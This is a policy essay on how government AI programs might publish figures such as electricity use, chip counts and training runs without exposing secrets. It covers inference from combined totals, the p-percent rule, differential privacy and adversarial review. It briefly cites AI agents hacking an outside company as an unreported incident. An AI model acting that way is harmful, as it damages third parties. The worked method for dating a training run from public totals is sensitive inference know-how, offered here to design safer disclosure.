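The public has a strong claim to this information because it bears the risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that policymakers don't adopt the wrong rules too early or wait too long to act. Near misses are more useful for that purpose than disasters because there should be more of them. Under California's current definitions, a report could show zero incidents in a year when AI agents hacked an outside company, which would reassure many readers more than it should.

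### The disclosures compared

| Disclosure | Secret most at risk | Main route | What an observer needs | Closest case, by analogy | What the public gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Timeline | Differencing between years | Chip prices, suppliers' accounts | NRO budget on the DOGE site | Knows the cost |
| Electricity | Location if regional, timeline if quarterly | Contrast, or calculation from a known law | Grid data, chip efficiency | CIA's estimate for the Urals | Can judge the effect on bills and supply |
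| Chips | Timeline, and method if listed by type | Calculation from a known law | Chip speeds, typical rates of use | Heine's reports on aircraft | Can check for waste and shortages |
| Number of sites | Location | Official confirmation, linkage | A list of suspected sites | Yandex's blurred sites | Little |
| Headcount | Location or method if broken down | Linkage | Job advertisements, career histories | Norwegian union votes | Can see how many people work on safety |
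| Training runs | Timeline | Official confirmation | Very little | Release of o1 | Can object before a model is finished |
| Loss or test scores | Timeline, some method | Comparison over time, telling omission | Model dates, an unchanged test | OpenAI's loss figures | Knows what the models can do |
| Safety incidents | Method and timeline, sometimes location | Linkage | News reports, dates of known models | Anthropic's numbered models | Knows about dangers |

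A table like this treats each total separately, as an official clearing documents one at a time might do. Rivals would use them together.

### How two harmless totals could date a training run

Suppose that every quarter a program publishes the number of AI chips it has in service and its average electricity use. All the numbers here are invented. The observer calculates the last column by dividing the electricity use by the number of chips.

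| Quarter | Chips in service | Average electricity use | Electricity per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 100,000 | 120 megawatts | 1.2 kilowatts |
| April–June | 150,000 | 180 megawatts | 1.2 kilowatts |
| July–September | 200,000 | 280 megawatts | 1.4 kilowatts |
| October–December | 200,000 | 360 megawatts | 1.8 kilowatts |

The electricity figures on their own look like steady growth. The chip figures show that the program expanded and then stopped, but not what it did with the chips. Dividing electricity use by the number of chips shows that each chip was using much more electricity by the end of the year, as an observer would expect if the program had moved from assorted experiments, which leave many chips idle at any moment, to one large training run that keeps nearly all of them busy.

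To date the start, the observer assumes that a chip uses 1.2 kilowatts in ordinary work, as in the first two quarters, and 1.8 kilowatts during the run, as in the last. The third quarter is a mixture of the two. If the run took up a fraction *f* of that quarter:

1.2 + 0.6*f* = 1.4

This gives an *f* of one third. A third of the 92 days from July to September is about 31 days, so the run began around August 31.

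The observer can also estimate how far the run has progressed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 200,000 chips perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, or about 8.5 × 10²⁶ operations over the 123 days from August 31 to the end of December.

The date depends on several assumptions. One is that all 200,000 chips were running from July 1. If they arrived gradually and the average for the quarter was 175,000, each used 1.6 kilowatts, and the run began earlier, around August 1. If summer cooling added 0.1 kilowatts per chip, the run began later, in mid-September. The observer also has to assume that both totals cover the same sites and that the chips are all of one type.

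The assumption that the whole program switched over at once is harder to check. If a third of the chips had been training since July 1 and the rest had joined in October, the two published quarterly totals would be the same as if every chip had trained for a third of the July-to-September quarter.

An observer with only these two tables could not be sure that there had been a training run. The program could instead have started running a finished model for thousands of civil servants, which would also keep the chips busy. It could have replaced old chips with the same number of more powerful ones. Thousands of small experiments could also have produced the same increase if someone had improved the scheduling software.

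Other information could narrow the possibilities. A chipmaker's shipping records might rule out a replacement of the chips, and a sudden shortage of computing for the program's other users would suggest one large training run. If the program announced a new model the following spring, an observer could interpret the old tables with much more confidence. The date of the run would be less useful by then, but it would show how long the program takes to train a model, which would help predict the next one.

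### Would disclosure invite sabotage or calm rivals?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage a rival that seems close to dominance through AI. They expect the sabotage to start with covert cyberattacks on training and possibly escalate to strikes on data centers. If they are right, publishing a program's locations and timelines could help an attacker decide where and when to strike.

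They still favor some transparency about data centers themselves. A government that can't see what a rival is doing might mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and attack it. The start date of a training run is also less useful to a saboteur than it sounds. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they might lose only hours or days of work if the power were cut halfway through. Destroying the chips would set a program back much further, whether or not a run was under way. Timing matters most to an attacker who wants to corrupt a model secretly during training.

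Disclosure could slow racing or speed it up, depending on whether the truth is less or more alarming than rivals had imagined. A rival that expected a program to reach a milestone in a year would probably relax on learning that the milestone was three years away, and speed up on learning that it was six months away.

The missile gap is the usual Cold War analogy. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a few. Better information ended the scare, but the United States still went on to build about a thousand land-based missiles. The analogy is imperfect because analysts could count missiles in satellite photographs, which show little of an AI program's progress.

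If a government published figures on its AI progress only when they would reassure rivals, the rivals would soon treat any silence as bad news. It could avoid this by committing to a fixed schedule, but it would then have to publish alarming figures too, and it would be tempted to stop publishing if it thought it was about to pull ahead.

The biggest data centers probably can't be hidden even if a state discloses nothing, since satellites can see their construction and power lines. But a rival that has found a building still has to work out who uses it and for what. The CIA knew about the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura before it knew that the complex made nuclear weapons. Offices and small laboratories are also much easier to hide than a data center that uses hundreds of megawatts.

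The usefulness of a location also depends on who is looking for it. A major power will probably find a large data center even without an official figure, but a militant group may not, just as insurgents had more to gain from Strava's map than governments with satellites did. Timelines are more useful to rival states, which could change their budgets because of a curve of test scores, than to militant groups, which could do little with one. It therefore makes sense to protect the locations of smaller sites even if foreign governments probably know them, and to judge timeline figures mainly by how a few capable states would react.

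There is very little direct evidence of how rival states would react. In the nearest recent example, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's loss figures by publishing its own and offering to cooperate. That is encouraging, but the two companies operate under the same government and had both already said they were worried about the risks. Rival states might trust each other's figures much less, and could see an offer to share them as an attempt to find out who was ahead.

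## How to publish totals without revealing their parts

Statistical agencies promise companies and households confidentiality, then publish thousands of totals calculated from their answers. A state AI program faces a similar problem, but with far fewer records. The agencies' tools for protecting confidentiality work best when many contributors share a total, and a state AI program might have only three sites.

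### Minimum counts

The simplest tool is a minimum count, which means withholding any figure that covers too few people or companies. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Desfontaines gives the example of withholding any count of people below five.

Requiring a minimum number of contributors works well for counts of people, because each person adds exactly one, but it is a poor safeguard for quantities such as electricity, where one contributor can be much larger than the others. If five sites use 960, 10, 10, 10 and 10 megawatts, their total of 1,000 meets a minimum of five contributors, but anyone who assumes that the largest site uses all of it will overestimate that site's use by only about 4%.

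### The p-percent rule

For quantities, *Methods for Tabular Data*, a guide to protecting published tables, prefers the p-percent rule to a simple limit on how much of a total the largest contributors can make up. The rule is based on how closely the best-informed contributor could estimate the largest one's figure. In business statistics, that is the second-largest company, which can subtract its own figure from the total. The agency publishes the total only if the resulting estimate could still be wrong by at least *p* percent:

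total − largest − second largest ≥ (*p* ÷ 100) × largest

Suppose an AI program's three sites use 700, 200 and 100 megawatts, and it wants to publish the total of 1,000. A rival that has learned the second site's figure from a utility's filing can subtract it, which leaves 800 for the other two. The rule assumes that the rival can estimate the smallest site's figure only to within 100% of its true value, so anywhere from 0 to 200. The rival's estimate for the largest site could therefore be anywhere from 600 to 800, and that uncertainty comes entirely from not knowing the smallest site's exact figure.

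If *p* is 10, the rule requires 10% of 700, or 70 megawatts, so the program can publish the total. If *p* is 20, the rule requires 140 megawatts, and the program can't publish it. The highest *p* at which the program can publish is about 14.

The result also depends on how much the rival knows. If it knows both of the smaller sites' figures, it can calculate the largest exactly, and no choice of *p* will help. If satellite photographs let it estimate the smallest site's use to within 30%, the uncertainty shrinks to 30 megawatts and the total fails even with *p* set at 10%. A variant called the pq rule lets an agency allow for this knowledge.

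A total can also comply with the rule and still be useful to a rival. The CIA's estimate of the power going to the Soviet enrichment plant was useful even with a 15% margin of error. A company may be satisfied if competitors can't estimate its sales to within 10%, but a program trying to hide the rough size of a site would need a much higher *p*.

If a total fails, the program could combine it with another figure. Adding 300 megawatts from other agencies' data centers would leave 400 megawatts of uncertainty around the largest site, enough to pass at 20%. But if those agencies also published their own total, anyone could subtract it. The program could instead withhold the figure, though it might then have to withhold others from which readers could calculate it. This can end up removing most of the data. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications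 to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics suppresses about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in its main tables of employment and wages.

Agencies can publish the rule they use, but *Methods for Tabular Data* advises them to keep the percentage *p* secret. Suppose readers can calculate from the rest of a table that a missing figure is between 80 and 120. If they also know that the agency leaves a margin of exactly 20% on either side of every missing figure, they can work out that the figure is 100.

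Withholding a total under the p-percent rule can itself reveal information about large contributors, as *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) warns. If an AI program published its electricity total for three years and then withheld it under this rule, a rival could infer that one site had come to dominate the total. It would be safer to choose a format, such as a broad range, that should still pass the rule several years later, and to keep using it.

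### Delay and fixed release dates

The p-percent rule protects the parts of a total, but the total itself can still reveal a program's timeline. If electricity use doubles, readers can see the increase in the published figure, however many sites it covers.

Delaying publication helps protect a timeline, but not a location. A figure published 18 months late might still show when a training run began, but by then the run has probably finished and a rival can no longer respond to it.

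Longer reporting periods also make events harder to date. In the earlier example of two harmless totals, quarterly figures for chips and electricity let an observer date the start of a training run to around August 31. Yearly averages would have been 162,500 chips and 235 megawatts, or about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. From these, the observer could still tell that the chips had run harder than usual at some point, but not when.

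If a program publishes new totals whenever something changes, readers can date the change and often tell it apart from other changes. If it publishes once a year on a fixed date, several changes are likely to fall between two reports, and the totals show only their net effect. For example, if a 200-megawatt site closes and the others grow by 150 megawatts, the total falls by only 50 megawatts. Announcing the closure separately would weaken this protection, as would frequent updates like the monthly ones Strava introduced for its map.

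### Added noise and differential privacy

An agency can also add a random number, called noise, to each total. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) argues that some randomness is essential, because exact figures published by a fixed method reveal individual records once enough of them are released.

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much the randomness has to hide. In words, every possible result must be about equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology replaced with a final version in 2025, give the formula:

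Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are any two data sets that differ in one person's data, *M* is the randomized method that produces the published result, and *S* is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. Including someone's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely when ε is 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1. Near and Darais describe values up to 1 as conservative, though many real systems have used values as high as 20.

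This is a stronger promise than the p-percent rule makes, because it holds whatever auxiliary data an observer has.

### Why noise works badly for three sites

The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the total. In a common method, the average size of the noise is that maximum change divided by ε. One person changes a population count by one, so at an ε of 1 the published count is off by about one person on average, which is too small an error to notice in a city of a million.

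For an AI program, the record to hide is a whole site. Hiding whether the 700-megawatt site exists would require adding noise averaging at least 700 megawatts to a total of 1,000. The published figure would be wrong by more than 700 megawatts about 37% of the time, and it would be negative about 12% of the time. Raising ε to 10 would reduce the average error to 70 megawatts, but it would provide very little privacy protection, because including the site could make some results 22,000 times as likely.

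Labor statisticians have the same difficulty with large employers. Webb and colleagues point out that enough noise to hide the Disneyland Resort in California, with about 36,000 employees, would make the region's statistics meaningless. They propose hiding only an employer's exact size, since everyone already knows it exists. If the AI program only wanted to make a 700-megawatt site hard to tell from one of 630 or 770 megawatts, the same method at an ε of 1 would need noise averaging 70 megawatts. The total would still be useful, but a rival could easily tell that one of the sites was very large.

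Repeated releases weaken even this protection. If the true total stays at 1,000 and the program adds fresh noise every quarter, a rival can average 16 quarterly figures and cut the typical error to about one-fourth that of a single figure. If the program instead reuses the same random number, a rival can subtract one report from the next to cancel the noise and find the exact change, as in the example of the closed site.

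Near and Darais explain that the ε values of separate releases add up, so an agency can set a total limit, called a privacy budget, and divide it among the releases. If 16 releases share a budget of 1 equally, each gets one sixteenth and needs 16 times as much noise as a single release using the whole budget. For the AI program, the noise would average 1,120 megawatts, which is more than the total being published.

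Other publishers' releases can also weaken the protection. Webb and colleagues count 54 owners of the US employment data, each of which can publish its own tables, and warn that combining a federal table with one state's could expose figures from another state. An AI program, its electricity suppliers and the national energy ministry could expose each other's figures in the same way if nobody tracked everything they had released.

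Noise has also become politically unpopular in the United States. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned it from all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under the order, the preferred method is coarsening, or giving less detail by rounding, grouping or using ranges, and suppression is allowed only as a last resort. According to North Carolina OSBM (2026), the state's budget office, Census Bureau officials have said that noise reduces trust because advanced techniques are hard to explain. Desfontaines expects the ban to make future statistics either much less useful or very unsafe. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

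Desfontaines is probably right about a census, which has millions of records and needs detailed local tables. The ban wouldn't apply to an AI program outside those two bureaus, but a program with three sites would lose little by not adding noise anyway. Rounding is easier to explain. If a government admitted adding random numbers to a secret program's accounts, it would have trouble getting anyone to believe them.

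### The 2009 list of nuclear sites

On May 7, 2009, the US Government Printing Office mistakenly put a 266-page draft list of civilian nuclear sites and activities on its website. The government had prepared the list for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The list included building and vault numbers for highly enriched uranium stored at a plant in Tennessee. The Federation of American Scientists found the list on June 1 and posted a copy.

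In *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, traced the mistake. The list had passed through many offices.

| Office | What it did | What it failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Departments of Energy and Commerce, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Checked their own facts and the combined draft for classified information | Mark the combined draft as sensitive under US rules |
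| State Department | Described the list as "Sensitive but Unclassified" | State plainly that Congress should not print it |
| National Security Council | Reviewed the list and the president's cover message | Give the White House clerks clear instructions |
| House parliamentarian | Read the one-page cover message and ordered printing | Read the list |
| House clerk's office | Asked four other offices or officials whether it could print the list | Ask the agencies that had written it |
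| Government Printing Office | Checked page numbers and format | Question the warning on nearly every page |

The document carried the IAEA's label "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", which had no legal force in the United States. The label confused a House clerk, who locked the document in a safe while asking for advice. The House security office suggested asking the IAEA, and an IAEA official in New York replied, correctly, that each country could decide for itself.

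GAO concluded that all of the offices shared the blame. Several agencies had reviewed the whole list more than once, but they were looking for classified information and assumed that the list would never become public. Nobody had the job of working out what a reader could learn from the whole list if it did.

Officials from Energy, Commerce and the NRC thought the release had not damaged national security, since most of the information was already public. Their agencies never formally assessed the damage, so the officials' opinion is weak evidence. The officials still considered the list sensitive because it gathered the information in one document. GAO recommended that the agencies agree on how to mark and handle such documents, and by February 2010 the NRC (2010) had told the Senate that it accepted the recommendation. Better labels would probably have prevented this accident, but they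 can't show whether a government's planned release would reveal a secret.

### A review that tries to find the secrets

In a better review, a separate team with no access to the program's files would try to infer the program's secrets from the planned release, everything the program had already published, and any outside data the team could find or buy.

Before seeing the planned release, the team would estimate where the sites were, how large each one was and when the next big training run would start. It would then read the release and revise its estimates. A referee who knew the true answers would check how much the estimates had improved. Suppose the team first estimated that the largest site used between 300 and 1,200 megawatts, then narrowed this to between 600 and 800. If the true figure was 700, the release helped the team a lot. If the estimates hardly improved, a rival would probably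 gain little from the release either.

The team should consist of outsiders because people who already know a secret tend to overestimate how obvious it is. The referee should not tell them which guesses were right, since that would officially confirm those guesses. If a figure proved too revealing, the program could round it, delay it or drop it, and then have a fresh team try again, because the first team would already have seen the more precise figure. One named official would take responsibility for the whole release.

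Statistical agencies already do parts of this. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) gives outside researchers guidance from the bureau's Disclosure Review Board on publishing results based on its confidential data. The bureau has also changed its methods in response to attacks. For decades it protected census tables mainly by swapping details between records. According to Desfontaines, it then realized that people could reconstruct individual records from the published tables, and it chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because this was the most useful method that prevented such attacks. By then it had published several censuses using the weaker method.

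A release could pass the review and still be unsafe. The CIA's engineer needed about five months to interpret the photograph of the Soviet control room, so a team with two weeks would probably have cleared it. A rival might also have spies, or find outside data that did not exist at the time of the review. The team should reconsider old releases whenever it reviews a new one, even though the program can't take them back. The team's reports would have to stay secret because they would show a rival how to make the same inferences.

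### What the public loses

Each of these tools also hides some information from the people the program is supposed to answer to, though a smaller group can often still see the full figure.

| Tool | What the public loses | Who could still see the full figure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | Local figures, which residents need most | Grid planners, in confidence |
| p-percent rule | The total when one site dominates, and a way to check the rule if *p* is secret | Auditors who know *p* |
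| Rounding or ranges | Small overruns and gradual changes | Auditors |
| Delay | The chance to object before the program spends the money | Legislators, before they vote |
| Fixed release dates | Prompt news of accidents | Safety regulators, immediately |
| Noise | Confidence that the figures match the accounts | Auditors who can check the true totals |

A figure should go only to cleared auditors or legislators if the review team can use it to infer an important secret and the public would learn almost nothing from any version vague enough to be safe. Electricity use at each site and advance notice of large training runs are good candidates for this restriction. The program could publish the notice of a training run after the run ends.

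GAO notes that the US National Security Council already sends classified documents directly to cleared congressional committee staff, bypassing the clerks who handle papers for printing. But legislators who learn something in secret can't easily tell voters why they are worried, and voters can't judge whether the legislators asked good questions. Auditors can partly make up for this by publishing their conclusions, for example that the program stayed within its budget, without the figures behind them.

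Some figures should stay public. Total yearly spending is the clearest example, since voters need it and a rival can learn little from it.

### Could the review become a pretext?

Officials could use the review to hide waste or failure by claiming that a secret team found the figures too dangerous to publish. The nuclear list gives some reason to worry about this. In *GAO*, a short article about the 2009 investigation, the Federation of American Scientists was surprised that GAO accepted the "sensitive" label and wanted strict new procedures even though publication had done no harm. Officials from the Energy and State departments also gave a reason that was not really about security. They worried that other countries would check whether the list was complete and press for more rigorous inspections, which would take inspectors away from countries such as Iran. But letting others check a declaration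 is part of what makes it credible.

Even before that case, some in Congress worried that officials were keeping unclassified documents from the public by improperly marking them as sensitive, according to an earlier GAO report with the same main title, *Managing Sensitive Information*.

The best protection is a review that can force publication as well as prevent it. Before the team starts, the program should decide how much a figure would have to improve the team's estimates to justify withholding it. Otherwise officials could cite any tiny improvement as a reason to withhold, and almost every figure helps a little. If the improvement is too small, the program would have to publish the figure unless it could explain to an outside auditor what the team had missed. If the improvement is large enough, the program should record the specific inference the figure allows, much as an agency would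 under the test suggested for judges, and set a date to reconsider. It should also tell the public how many figures it withheld.

This would be harder to abuse than the mosaic argument because the referee can check the team's estimates against the truth. But the program could still choose a friendly referee or show auditors only its most convincing cases. Something similar happened in inspections of the Energy Department's classification decisions, according to another 2006 GAO report also titled *Managing Sensitive Information*. At some sites, inspectors could look at whatever they wanted, but at others they saw only documents from collections that site officials had chosen in advance, and the inspectors did not disclose the difference in their reports. Auditors of an AI program should therefore choose for themselves which withheld figures to examine, preferably at random, and publish how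 they chose them.
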